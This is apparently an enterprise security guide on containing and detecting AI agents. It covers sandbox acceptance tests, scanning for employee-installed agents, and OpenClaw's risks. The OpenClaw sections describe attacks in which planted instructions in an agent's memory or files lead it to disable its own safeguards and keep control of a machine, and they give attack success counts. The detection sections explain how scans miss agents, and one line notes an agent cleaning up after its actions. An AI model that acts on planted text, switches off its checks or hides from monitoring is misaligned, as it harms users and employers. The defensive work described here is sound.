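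| Default-deny egress | Yes, or control its only network connection | Upkeep of the list and blocked legitimate work |
| Storage wiped between sessions | Yes | Files and software must load again |
| Credential broker | No, if services refuse other credentials | Set-up for every service |
| Registry and gateway | No, if tools refuse other callers | Reviews, and fewer completed tasks if the tools are too narrow |
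| Policy process beside the agent | Yes | Not yet measured |
| Role-scoped account | No, if the agent has no other login | Tasks fail when a permission is missing |

If a supplier runs the platform, the company can still set up role-scoped accounts itself.

### Acceptance tests

Each test should pair a forbidden action with a similar permitted one, as Kenney and colleagues did, and the tester should write down the expected results beforehand. The tester should run code directly in the agent's environment for the first six tests, because a model might refuse a request that the controls would have allowed.

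1. **Files.** The code opens a file that belongs to the task, then tries one outside its folder and one on the host. Only the first attempt should succeed.
2. **Connections.** The code contacts an approved service, an unapproved website and an unapproved numerical address. It also tries the internal address from which cloud machines obtain their own credentials. Only the approved service should respond.
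3. **Approved destinations.** The tester tries to send an invented customer record to a private test account at an approved service. If it arrives, the rule is too broad.
4. **Credentials.** The broker uses a test key for a permitted request. The tester then searches the agent's files, settings and logs for the key, and tries to use the broker with another service.
5. **Accounts.** Using a read-only account, the tester reads a record and tries to change it with a tool, a command and a script. The service should reject every change.
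6. **Storage.** One trial user saves a marked file and ends the session. A second user then searches a new session for it.
7. **Changed tools.** The tester adds a delete function to a harmless test tool, then changes only its description and leaves the version number alone. The gateway should hold back both changes until someone approves them.
8. **Ordinary work.** Employees supply typical tasks, and the tester plants canaries in the files. The tester counts how many tasks the agent completes and how often a canary ends up where it shouldn't. Each task needs several runs.
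9. **Shutdown.** The tester stops the agent in the middle of a task, withdraws its access and measures how long anything still works.

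## Finding agents that employees have installed

The safeguards on a shared platform apply only to agents that run on it. If an employee installs an agent on a laptop or connects one to a work mailbox, the company has to find it before it can assess the risk. It can look in network logs, software inventories, data from monitoring software on laptops (endpoint monitoring) and lists of the outside apps that employees have allowed to access their work accounts.

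### What each kind of record shows

The table applies the four records to five invented cases at the retailer.

| Agent | Network log | Software inventory | Endpoint monitoring | List of connected apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent on a work laptop | Connection to a model provider | Sometimes listed | Visible | Visible only if the employee connected it to a work account |
| Home-made script on a work laptop | Connection to a model provider | Nothing | Visible while it runs | Usually nothing |
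| Agent on a personal laptop at home, connected to a work mailbox | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Visible |
| Outside web service connected to a work mailbox | At most, visits to its website | Nothing | Nothing | Visible |
| Agent operating a signed-in browser on a personal laptop at home | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

**Network logs** show which outside services the company's computers contact, but not which program opened the connection. Canale and Soulis point out that an approved application and an unapproved script look alike if they call the same model provider. The logs may also miss laptops used at home. An agent that uses a model stored on the laptop needs no outside connection to reach it, and some agents reach their model through a reseller or relay with an unfamiliar name. Encrypted Client Hello, an internet standard published in March 2026, hides the server's name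 when a connection opens, although the IP address may still identify the server.

**Software inventories** list installed programs, but their coverage varies. On enrolled Windows computers, Microsoft's device management service, Intune, lists only registered desktop programs and Windows Store apps, according to Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026). An agent that runs as a code editor extension may therefore not be listed separately from the editor. A home-made script has no installer, so it won't be listed either. An inventory also doesn't show whether anyone uses a program.

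**Endpoint monitoring** can show which programs are running, what other programs they start and which services they contact. It gives the most detail about a local agent, but the company has to install it on laptops it manages. Some products record events continuously, while others scan at intervals and can miss an agent that runs between scans.

**Lists of connected apps** come from the company's own accounts, so they work whatever machine the agent runs on. They show permissions that an employee has granted to an outside app, but not an agent that uses the employee's browser session.

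### Nine classes of agent and six layers of evidence

Canale and Soulis sort the agent software found on Windows computers into nine classes. They also describe six layers of evidence:

- **Identity:** the program's file name, location and publisher.
- **Runtime:** its commands and the other programs it starts.
- **Network:** its connections and the services at the other end.
- **Installation:** records that an installer or package manager leaves behind.
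- **Configuration:** settings, connected MCP servers and downloaded models.
- **History:** traces of earlier use.

| Class | Example | Layers that usually hold evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code | All six |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | All six |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor | All six |
| Agents and assistants inside other editors | GitHub Copilot | All six |
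| Programs that run models locally | Ollama | All six |
| Browsers and browser extensions with agents | Perplexity Comet | All except network |
| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI | All except identity and history |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model and runs commands | Runtime and network, sometimes configuration |
| Supporting software | MCP servers and relays | All except history |

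One agent can belong to several classes. For example, Claude Code may run inside an editor and start its own MCP servers. The scheme includes no network evidence for browsers because Canale and Soulis deliberately leave web traffic to the company's proxy.

A packaged coding agent is much easier to recognise than a short script, even when both do the same work. Canale and Soulis compared what each left on one computer:

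| Layer | Claude Code | Home-made Python script |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A program with a recognisable location | Only the general program that runs Python |
| Runtime | Starts command shells | Starts a command shell |
| Network | Connects to Anthropic's model service | Connects to Anthropic's model service |
| Installation | Editor extension, software package and launcher | Nothing |
| Configuration | Settings and data folders | Nothing |
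| History | Recent activity in its project folder | Nothing |

A search for known products would find Claude Code in several places, but the script can be detected only by what it does while it is running.

### The behavioural-twin argument

An obvious way to find the script is to look for suspicious behaviour, such as a program that keeps an internet connection open and runs commands. Canale and Soulis argue that this can't work by itself:

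1. The observable facts about a running program fall into two groups. Its behaviour includes the programs it starts and the number and timing of its connections. Its identity includes the names of the software and of the services it contacts.
2. A purely behavioural detector uses only the first group.
3. Two programs can behave identically although one is an agent and the other is not. For example, one script may contact a model and send commands to a shell, while a copy of it contacts an ordinary software library in the same way.
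4. The detector must give both programs the same verdict. It either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the other program.

They call such a pair behavioural twins. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the practical dispute is over the third premise. Exact twins exist, but it is less clear how often real agents and ordinary programs behave similarly enough to confuse a good detector.

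Canale and Soulis concede that a richer behavioural detector might distinguish agents from ordinary software. A model often sends its answer in small pieces, and an agent may run a command just after an answer ends. Ordinary software may not show those patterns. Their argument therefore counts against simple rules about connections and commands, but a detector that uses timing might still work.

Knowing which model provider a program contacts isn't enough to identify an agent either, because a chat program can contact the same provider. Agent Detector, the open-source program that Canale and Soulis built, reports a probable agent if a program contacts a known model service and has also started a command shell, directly or through another program. Its catalogue covers 39 tools and has 184 entries for model services and related hosts.

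### Testing the argument on one workstation

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on a Windows laptop with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads. The AI components, such as an MCP server running alone, did not meet the researchers' definition of an agent. The harmless workloads were three behavioural twins, five common developer tasks and a script that had inherited a setting for a model service.

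Most of the synthetic agents kept a connection open and sent harmless commands to a shell. Those that contacted real model services used invalid keys, so the services refused the requests and no model answered. Canale and Soulis ran each test for about half a minute and repeated the whole set five times.

An evaluation compared Agent Detector with two behavioural rules and a search for known program names. The narrow rule flagged programs such as Python that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The broad rule applied the same test to any program. The name search found none of the 12 synthetic agents.

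In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of agents found. Both use the majority result of the five runs with ordinary user rights.

| Detector | Agents found | Harmless workloads flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
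| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. They missed an agent that used a local model and one that operated a browser without starting a shell. Agent Detector also found all three AI components, while each behavioural rule found one.

Canale and Soulis say the test is too small to rank the detectors. The 95% confidence intervals for recall overlap, running from 0.74 to 1.00 for Agent Detector, 0.52 to 0.98 for the broad rule and 0.43 to 0.95 for the narrow one. The intervals for precision overlap too. Precision also depends on how many twins the testers include. Without the three twins, the narrow rule's precision would have been 9 out of 10, or 0.90.

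The perfect scores overstate Agent Detector's performance for other reasons. It found two of the agents in only three of the five runs. Canale and Soulis had also corrected it after earlier versions failed on five of the test cases, so its results on those cases don't show how it would handle new ones. In a separate set of five runs with administrator rights, its recall was 0.92.

One of the corrected faults is relevant to other companies. An early version flagged a harmless script because the script had inherited a setting that pointed to a model service. Developers who use a company-approved gateway may have the same setting, so many ordinary programs would have looked like agents.

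### How timing affects a scan

The detector usually scanned each synthetic agent seconds after it started, when the evidence was fresh. Canale and Soulis therefore ran a separate test with an agent that called a model every ten seconds and closed each connection after five seconds. The detector found this agent in 15 of 40 scans run at random times (38%, with a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 54%).

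A real agent may also be idle for most of the day. If it works for one 20-minute period a day and the company scans every hour, there is a one-in-three chance that a scan falls within that period. The daily chance of finding the agent is then about 0.33 × 0.38 ≈ 13%. If each day is independent, the chance of finding it at least once in ten working days is 1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%. A single clean scan is therefore weak evidence that an employee doesn't use an agent.

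Continuous connections can also be hard to identify, because some model providers share internet addresses with unrelated websites. Agent Detector therefore identifies the service a program is using from the laptop's temporary record of recently requested domain names. In tests with four such providers, it could no longer identify any connection after 295 seconds, although the agents remained connected. Connections to Anthropic stay recognisable because it publishes addresses reserved for its own service.

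The detector also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one that used an unknown relay and one inside a virtual machine. Canale and Soulis do not expect any endpoint detector to defeat a determined user with administrator rights. The program is aimed mainly at employees who install agents to get their work done and don't try to hide them.

Frequent scans use little processor time or memory. A scan took a median of 154 milliseconds and used about 22 MB of memory at its peak. Hourly scans would use less than ten seconds of processor time per laptop per day. Continuous monitoring, which Canale and Soulis did not test, should catch more short-lived agents, but it produces more data to store and review.

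### Microsoft's discovery of local agents

A company that already uses Microsoft's security products may not need a separate scanner to find common agents. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which monitors company computers, can now discover local agents on Windows and macOS. Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026), published on 29 October, says the feature covers more than 50 agents and MCP servers. They include:

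- command-line agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI;
- desktop programs such as ChatGPT Desktop and Claude Desktop;
- code editors such as Cursor;
- editor extensions such as Cline and GitHub Copilot;
- OpenClaw and related agents.

The company needs a Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 licence or higher, and an administrator must already have enrolled each computer in Defender. According to documentation for the June preview, Defender Antivirus also had to be running in active mode, and government and national clouds were not supported. A company should check whether those two conditions still apply.

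For each agent, Defender shows the version, the user account, the device and when it found the agent. It can also show which MCP servers the user has configured. According to Microsoft, Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. It therefore counts one agent when an employee uses Claude Code in 15 folders on one laptop, and two when the employee uses it on two laptops.

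Defender can also map the resources that the employee's account can reach. This helps a company decide which agents to investigate first, but it doesn't show that an agent has used those resources.

A separate "Shadow AI" page in the Microsoft 365 admin center covers far fewer agents. In August, Microsoft (2026) listed seven: OpenClaw, ChatGPT Desktop, Ollama Desktop, Poe Desktop, Claw/ZeroClaw, OpenCode and Claude Desktop. The page was still in preview and could block only OpenClaw. It required a Microsoft 365 E5 licence, Defender for Endpoint and Intune enrolment, and an administrator had to opt in to the preview programme. In May, Microsoft had required only the cheaper E3 licence.

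Those seven did not include Claude Code, even though Defender could recognise it. An administrator who checks only the "Shadow AI" page could conclude that nobody uses Claude Code even if dozens of developers do.

Both features look for products that Microsoft already supports. Canale and Soulis found nothing in the documentation about detecting agents that are not products, such as home-made scripts, so a company needs another way to find those.

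### Personal devices and agents in the cloud

Endpoint tools and network logs normally miss agents on personal laptops at home, as well as agents that an outside service hosts.

Microsoft's Agent 365, a service for managing a company's agents, can list agents hosted by companies such as Salesforce, Amazon and Anthropic, but an administrator first has to connect each platform (Microsoft, 2026). This helps find agents on platforms the company uses officially, but not those an employee runs through a private subscription.

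The company can still look for access to its own accounts. When an employee connects an outside service to a work mailbox, the service usually requests permission through OAuth. The company's identity system can then record the app's name, the employee, the permissions and the date. An administrator can review these records in four steps:

1. Export the connected apps for email, files, calendars, code and customer records. Some services keep their own lists, including keys that employees have created for programs.
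2. Start with apps that can read all of an employee's mail, send messages or change files. Then look for permission to keep working while the employee is away, which a background agent needs.
3. Check who publishes the app and what it does. A harmless-looking name may belong to an agent, while an app with "AI" in its name may only correct spelling.
4. Compare the permission with recent use. An app that has read thousands of messages deserves attention before one that nobody has used for a year.

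An ordinary calendar tool and an agent may have the same permissions and make similar requests, so the administrator may have to ask the employee or the publisher whether a language model chooses the app's actions.

Some forms of access don't appear in these lists. An employee may give a service their password, forward mail to a private account or let an agent operate a browser that is already signed in. Mail settings can reveal forwarding, and sign-in logs may show an unfamiliar device or a data centre's IP address. These settings and logs don't help much when an agent works in the employee's normal browser on their usual laptop.

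### Privacy and employment law

Searching for agents is also a form of employee monitoring. Canale and Soulis discuss the EU and French rules, which companies there have to consider before the first scan.

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the employer needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Canale and Soulis suggest relying on the employer's legitimate interest in securing its systems, and advise against relying on consent because employees are rarely free to refuse their employer. Public authorities cannot use legitimate interest as a basis for their official tasks. The employer must also tell employees what data it collects and collect only what it needs. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk to employees' rights, the employer must assess its effects before starting. Canale and Soulis recommend assuming that a scanner that runs hourly on every laptop requires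 this assessment.

French employers must tell employees about a monitoring tool before it collects information about them. Those with at least 50 employees must also inform and consult the works council before introducing monitoring. Any restriction on employees' rights must be justified and proportionate, and the French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive. Rules differ by country, so a company with staff abroad needs advice for each one.

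These rules affect the scanner's design. The scanner usually needs the name of the program or service to identify an agent, but not the employee's prompts or files. Agent Detector doesn't read prompts or file contents, and doesn't save secret keys.

Even limited data can become intrusive over time, because hourly records of an active agent can show when an employee starts work, takes breaks and finishes. The company should decide how long to keep the records and who may search them. Removing employees' names may not make a report anonymous, because most laptops have only one user.

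### Silent detection or a notice to the user

Microsoft's deployment guidance, as quoted by Canale and Soulis, says users "are not notified or affected" when its scans run. Agent Detector instead opens a window that lists the agents it has found, marks those the company has approved and links to the company's AI policy. The employee has to tick a box before closing the window.

Canale and Soulis favour a notice because many employees install agents in good faith and may not know the policy. A notice gives employees the rules when they need them, with links to approved alternatives. The company also gets a record of which version of the policy it showed them.

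That record doesn't prove that the employee read anything. Any program running under the employee's account, in principle including the agent, can write the same record. Notices also interrupt people, including those who have done nothing wrong when there is a false alarm. Agent Detector repeats the notice at every scan that finds an unapproved agent, which could mean eight or more interruptions in a working day. Canale and Soulis acknowledge the risk of notice fatigue. Showing the notice once for each newly found agent and each policy change would be less disruptive.

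A good compromise is to tell staff about the monitoring in advance, then run it without individual pop-up notices for a trial period. The company can use the trial to correct false alarms and complete its list of approved agents before employees see any notices. In France, telling staff in advance is necessary even if the company never uses individual notices.

### A search order for a company starting from nothing

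1. **Set the rules for the search.** Decide what data the company needs, who may see it and when to delete it. Complete any legal assessment and staff consultation, and tell employees what will happen.
2. **Ask employees.** Give them a short form for declaring agents, including home-made scripts and agents on personal devices. Promise that an honest declaration will lead to a review, not automatic punishment. Some people will still stay silent. In a 2025 survey cited by Canale and Soulis, 61% of employees said they had avoided revealing their use of AI.
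3. **Review connected apps.** This requires no new software on laptops and can reveal agents on any device. Start with mail, shared files and code.
4. **Use existing inventories and discovery features.** Search for known agents, editor extensions and MCP servers. Record which computers the tools don't cover, so that nobody mistakes a gap for a clean result.
5. **Search network logs for model services.** Compare the results with the approved applications. If an unexplained connection comes from a managed laptop, use endpoint records to identify the program.
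6. **Try an endpoint scan on a small group.** Include developers, because their ordinary tools are likely to cause the most false alarms. Test it with an approved agent, a harmless home-made agent and an ordinary script that behaves similarly.
7. **Confirm each finding with the employee.** A leftover folder may belong to a program they removed months ago, and a background service may run without anyone using the agent. Add each confirmed agent to the company's list of agents.
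8. **Repeat the search.** Review connected apps at least monthly and update the list of known agents as products change. Check again after an employee reports that they have removed an agent, because its access to an account may remain.

Repeated searches matter because agents can create other unapproved software, such as scheduled scripts and MCP servers. Canale and Soulis use a simple model to show how this could get out of hand. Let *X* be the number of these creations, *δ* the share that disappears each month, *φ* the share that are agents themselves, and *σ* the number of new creations each of those agents makes in a month. If employees' agents add another *B* per month, next month's total is:

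(1 − *δ* + *σφ*)*X* + *B*

If *σφ* is greater than *δ*, the total grows exponentially. Suppose *σφ* is 0.10 and the company removes 5% of the creations each month. The total then grows by 5% a month even if employees' agents add nothing. If the company instead removes 15% each month and employees' agents add 0.5 creations per employee, the total settles at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 per employee.

Canale and Soulis chose the values in their model for illustration and know of no measurement of *σ*. No evidence yet shows that any company has reached the point of exponential growth. Even so, when a company finds an agent, it should also look for the scripts, scheduled tasks and MCP servers the agent has created, which may keep running after the employee uninstalls the agent.

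## Blocking, limiting or replacing employee-installed agents

A company that finds an employee-installed agent can forbid it, block it technically, limit what the employee's work accounts allow, or offer an approved agent for the same work. How well each response works depends mainly on whether the agent runs on a company laptop, a personal laptop connected to work accounts, or an outside service's servers.

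OpenClaw is the best-documented example. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it as open source in November 2025, and Chinese technology companies soon offered their own versions. Ben Seri of the security company Zafran told Fortune (2026) that OpenClaw has "no rules". Part of its appeal is that users can customise it almost without limits.

### How OpenClaw runs and what it inherits

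Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research analysed OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026. Its central program runs on the user's computer and takes requests through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It then works in the usual agent loop, using tools that can run commands, open files and operate the browser. Users can extend it with skills, which are add-ons containing instructions, and sometimes scripts, for one kind of task.

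OpenClaw also keeps a long-term memory of earlier conversations and the user's preferences. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) points out that text an attacker gets into that memory can influence later tasks long after the original message has gone.

The program typically runs with the user's privileges, so it can use the same files, saved keys and signed-in browser sessions as the user. On a developer's laptop, these may give it access to the company's cloud services and customer data. Someone who takes over the employee's private account on the chat app may also be able to send commands to the program on the work computer.

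OpenClaw's developers had built in several defences by February:

- The owner approves each device and private contact before it can give the agent orders, and lists who may address the agent in group chats.
- The owner can restrict which tools and plugins the agent uses.
- Containers can isolate tools and group conversations from the rest of the computer.
- A malware scanner checks skills, and a rule-based audit checks the settings.

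However, the main conversation ran outside any container by default. The permission rules also applied at four levels (the whole installation, the agent, the session and the tool), with a complicated order of precedence. A user could weaken a protection by mistake, and the audit might not flag it because the setting was valid, even though the user had not intended it.

### Why IBM Research considers self-modification inherent

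OpenClaw acts as the user, so it can edit its own code and settings just as the user can. Eykholt and colleagues argue that no patch will remove this weakness. A planted instruction could make the agent switch off its own safeguards. If the computer also grants administrator rights without asking for a password, a manipulated agent could change users' passwords and keep control of the machine. Unlike a programming error, this weakness comes from the same power that makes the agent useful, so correcting it would take away something the user wants.

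Eykholt and colleagues present the attack as a theoretical possibility and did not carry it out. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) summarises an experiment that makes it more plausible. Multi-step attacks that left lasting changes in the agent's own working files succeeded 95.5% of the time, even with models that had strongly resisted ordinary planted instructions.

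The argument applies to an agent that runs under the employee's own account. If an administrator runs OpenClaw under a separate account and makes its settings read-only, the agent can't change them without escaping that account. It also loses access to the employee's files and browser sessions, and that access is often why the employee installed it. A company can enforce this setup on its own machines, but an employee can undo it on a personal laptop.

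OpenClaw's makers do not claim to protect an employer from the user. Under OpenClaw's documented security model, anyone who can change the central program's settings counts as a trusted operator, and this always includes an employee who installs the agent.

### The April 2026 evaluation

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and five products based on it. Its 205 test cases fall into 13 categories that follow the stages of a break-in, from exploring a network to stealing or destroying data. The table shows how many attacks succeeded. The last column leaves out the 43 cases of reconnaissance and discovery, which often use commands that administrators also run legitimately, such as listing a computer's network connections.

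| Product | Successful attacks, of 205 | Without reconnaissance and discovery, of 162 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw (MiniMax) | 33 | 12 |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | 40 | 14 |
| OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | 50 | 24 |
| ArkClaw (Volcano Engine) | 61 | 32 |
| KimiClaw (Moonshot) | 84 | 50 |
| AutoClaw (Zhipu) | 102 | 67 |
| QClaw (Tencent) | 113 | 75 |

For OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini, 26 of the 40 successes were reconnaissance or discovery, so the last column makes more difference there than for QClaw. QClaw carried out 12 of 14 attempts to obtain passwords and keys and 12 of 15 attempts to send data out, while OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini carried out none in either category.

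The products used different models, so the table compares combinations of model and software. QClaw ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and AutoClaw on GLM-4.6V. The fairest comparison is between OpenClaw and KimiClaw, which both ran on Kimi K2.5. In tests of attacks that try to spread to other computers, one in 12 succeeded against OpenClaw and eight in 12 against KimiClaw, even though KimiClaw's website rejected messages containing certain sensitive terms. The harness, meaning the software around the model, therefore seems to matter as well as the model.

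Most of the examples Wang and colleagues describe are requests made directly to the agent, so the results are better evidence of what an agent will do for someone who can give it orders than of how often a malicious email would succeed. The results also predate OpenClaw 2.0. The spread across products and models matters more to an employer than any single figure, because an employee can switch between them without telling anyone.

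### A patched flaw and malicious add-ons

OpenClaw has also had ordinary security flaws. The best known is CVE-2026-25253. If a user clicked a malicious link, an attacker could obtain the token that controlled the agent and then run programs on the user's computer. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw, but a company can enforce updates only on machines it manages.

Malicious skills are harder to deal with because scanners often produce conflicting results. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis that ran three scanners on 67,453 skills submitted to OpenClaw's public marketplace. Of the skills flagged as malicious by any scanner, more than 80% were flagged by only one, and 0.69% were flagged by all three. A clean result from one scanner is therefore weak grounds for approving a skill. Some of the skills flagged by only one scanner may be harmless, so these figures don't measure how many were dangerous.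 The installer may also be unsafe. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* reports that researchers found malware on GitHub disguised as OpenClaw packages.

### Four responses on three kinds of machine

| Response | Company laptop | Personal laptop with work accounts | Cloud-hosted personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid | The company can check whether staff comply | The company can check only its own account records | The company can check only its own account records |
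| Block technically | Works for agents that the company's tools recognise and can block | Not possible on the laptop | Not possible on the service's servers |
| Limit work accounts | Reduces what the agent can reach, but the agent may look like the employee | Can refuse the laptop altogether | Can refuse the agent's connection to mail and files |
| Offer an approved agent | Can replace the agent if it does the same work | Can replace it if staff can use it where they work | Can replace it if it also works while the employee is away |

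Limiting work accounts is the only one of the four options that gives the company an enforcement point in every column. It is also the least visible to employees, who may not understand why a tool has stopped working. The company should tell them why, or they may look for a workaround that the company can't see.

### What technical blocking presupposes

In August 2026, Microsoft's "Shadow AI" preview recognised seven agents but could block only OpenClaw, and only on Windows computers enrolled in Intune, because the block is an Intune policy. Administrators also had to set up a network service on those computers to see how much data an agent sent and received.

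Suppose the imaginary retailer has found 40 unapproved agents. Of these, 24 are on enrolled Windows laptops, six on company Macs, seven on personal laptops and three in the cloud. If nine of the 24 are OpenClaw, the feature can block only those nine. The retailer would have to find other ways to deal with the remaining 31, including 15 on enrolled Windows laptops.

A company can block more by allowing its laptops to run only approved programs. This works well for staff who use a fixed set of applications. It is difficult for developers, who write and run new programs every day, and a home-made agent may be a script run by an approved copy of Python. Removing administrator rights helps protect the block, but employees can still install agents that need only their own folder.

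Companies can also block the agent's connections. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) describes three products that companies use for this. A secure web gateway restricts access to particular sites, and a cloud access security broker monitors traffic between staff and online services. Data loss prevention software inspects what leaves a laptop or mail system, and can block a transfer or ask the employee to justify it. All three work only on traffic or devices that the company controls. Blocking a model provider's address would also disable approved software that uses the same provider.

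Employees can get round a technical block by moving to a personal computer, choosing a product that isn't on the blocklist, or using a hosted version of the same agent. A company should therefore test the block with at least one variant of the agent, such as QClaw, and repeat the test after updates. It should also review connected apps a few weeks after introducing the block, because employees may have replaced the agent on their laptops with one that connects as an outside app.

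### Limits that still work on an unmanaged machine

The company still controls its own accounts and data when it has no control over the employee's computer. Five limits follow from this.

| Limit | What it restricts | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Access that depends on device status | Agents on personal computers | Agents on managed laptops, and outside apps that already have permission |
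| Short sessions | How long a session works without a new sign-in | An agent that works while the employee is signed in |
| Administrator approval of outside apps | Agents that request access to mail, files or calendars | An agent in the employee's browser, forwarded mail and shared passwords |
| Less data per account | What any agent in that account can read | Whatever the employee still needs |
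| Download limits | Copying in bulk | Slow copying, and text that the agent reads on the screen |

**Device status.** The identity system can refuse sign-ins from computers that the company doesn't manage. A milder version lets people view documents in a browser on personal computers but not save them. Either version can cause problems for contractors and for staff who read mail on their own phones, so a company may want to apply the strict version only to its most sensitive systems.

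The device check can also miss cloud-hosted agents. An employee may sign in on a managed laptop, pass the check and grant access to an outside service, which then connects from its own servers. The company needs app approval to block this access.

**Short browser sessions** limit how long someone can use a copied session. Cutting the limit from 30 days to eight hours reduces the maximum time by a factor of 90. Signing in again should require something the agent can't supply, such as a physical security key, because an agent with access to the employee's mailbox could read a code sent there. Outside apps often have permission to renew their own access, so the company has to set a separate limit for them.

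**App approval** is the most direct limit on a cloud-hosted agent. The company turns off employees' ability to grant access themselves and has an administrator review each request. This doesn't necessarily cancel earlier permissions, so the administrator should also review them and withdraw any that nobody can justify. Reviews have to be quick, because an employee who waits three weeks for an answer may instead forward work email to a private account, where the company has no control over it.

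Companies can limit what an employee-installed agent reads by giving each account access to less data. If the retailer's buyer can open 6,000 documents but needs only the 900 in the purchasing library, removing access to the rest cuts what any agent using the account could read by 85%.

Bello and Hastings describe a 2026 case in which an employee of a US community bank used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank reported the incident to the financial regulator, blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to data. Blocking sites may not affect a personal device on a home connection, but tighter access reduces the data an employee can upload from one.

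**Download limits.** The company can cap the number of files an account downloads in a day, or allow people to read confidential documents only in a browser. An agent that operates the browser can still copy the text page by page, but this is slower than downloading a whole folder and gives the company more time to notice.

A company can test all five limits with a harmless agent and a trial account with invented records. The tester runs the agent on a personal laptop, then connects it as an outside app, and finally lets it operate a signed-in browser. The agent will probably get furthest in the browser, which shows how much the company still leaves to the employee.

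### The case for banning OpenClaw

Several companies banned OpenClaw within weeks of it becoming popular, according to a Wired report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*.

Jason Grad, cofounder of the internet proxy tools company Massive, warned its 20 employees about OpenClaw on 26 January 2026, before any of them had installed it. He called the policy "mitigate first, investigate second". At Meta, an executive told a team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs, because its unpredictability could lead to a privacy breach.

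The software company Valere banned OpenClaw on 29 January. Its chief executive, Guy Pistone, feared that an agent on a developer's machine could get into cloud services and clients' information, including credit card data. He also worried that OpenClaw was good at cleaning up after some of its actions.

The Chinese restrictions followed in March. Notices warned state agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers, according to ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. Some staff had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it. Some notices also covered personal phones on the employer's network, while others only required prior approval. The stated concern was security, since the agent needs broad access to private data and can communicate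 externally. At the same time, several Chinese cities were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies that built products on OpenClaw.

A ban on employee-installed agents costs almost nothing, takes effect the same day and stops employees who would have installed one without thinking about the risk. It also gives the company clear grounds to remove any agent it finds.

The wording of a ban determines which agents it covers. Massive's rule covered company hardware and "work-linked accounts", so it also applied to an agent that reads work mail from a private computer, which a rule about work laptops alone would allow. A ban that names only OpenClaw would allow its variants, and product names soon go out of date. Interest in OpenClaw had fallen substantially from its March peak by the end of August, according to *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*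 (Franzen, 2026).

### The case that bans push use out of sight

Critics of bans argue that employees keep using the banned tools but stop talking about it. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* cites a 2025 MIT study in which only 40% of companies had bought a language model subscription, while workers at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. DNV, which sells security services, concludes that bans have led employees to hide their use.

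The figures do not establish that. They don't compare companies that banned AI with companies that didn't, and the gap could arise wherever an employer had not bought any AI tools. A survey of 48,000 people cited by Canale and Soulis comes closer, because 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. It shows that many people ignore rules, but not how many would have used AI if there were no rules. Both studies cover AI in general, not agents.

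Bello and Hastings offer what looks like more direct support. They modelled five levels of governance and found that prohibition leaves risk close to where it started. Their main measure is the share of existing safety frameworks that a company can't enforce on personal AI accounts. With *T* as the share of seven kinds of technical control that the company uses, the gap is:

0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × *T*)

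At the lowest level, prohibition, a company has a written ban but no technical controls, so *T* is 0 and the gap stays at 0.77. At the highest level, *T* is 1 and the gap falls to about 0.08. This result follows from how Bello and Hastings define prohibition, and they say the model is not empirical. The model has no term for employees who obey a ban, hide their use or switch to an approved tool. It also leaves out companies that combine a ban with technical controls, as the community bank did when it blocked unapproved AI sites.

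Samsung's 2023 ban on AI chatbots doesn't settle this debate either, though both sides could cite it. Samsung imposed it after engineers entered confidential source code into ChatGPT, but Bello and Hastings note that the company allowed the use of ChatGPT when the leak happened. The case shows that approved use can leak data, but it is little evidence of whether the ban worked.

A ban without enforcement will not stop everyone, and a company shouldn't lower its estimate of the possible harm just because it has such a ban. But no study cited here shows that a ban is worse than having no rule. A ban could plausibly lead employees to hide their agents, especially if they fear punishment and have no approved tool. A company can reduce this risk by setting an end date for the ban, letting employees request exceptions and promising not to punish those who honestly declare their agents.

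Valere came close to this approach. A week after banning OpenClaw, the company let its research team test it on an employee's old computer. The team advised limiting who could give the agent orders and putting a password on its control panel, but warned that users must "accept that the bot can be tricked". Pistone then gave a team 60 days to find out whether OpenClaw could be made secure enough for business, and was prepared to give up on it if not.

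### Approved alternatives and enterprise versions

An approved agent removes a reason to use an unapproved one only if it does the same work. An employee who installed OpenClaw to sort mail overnight gains little from a chatbot that can't open the mailbox. The company should ask what employees use their agents for before choosing a product. Some employees will keep the old agent for tasks the new one won't do, so the company should track use of both after the launch.

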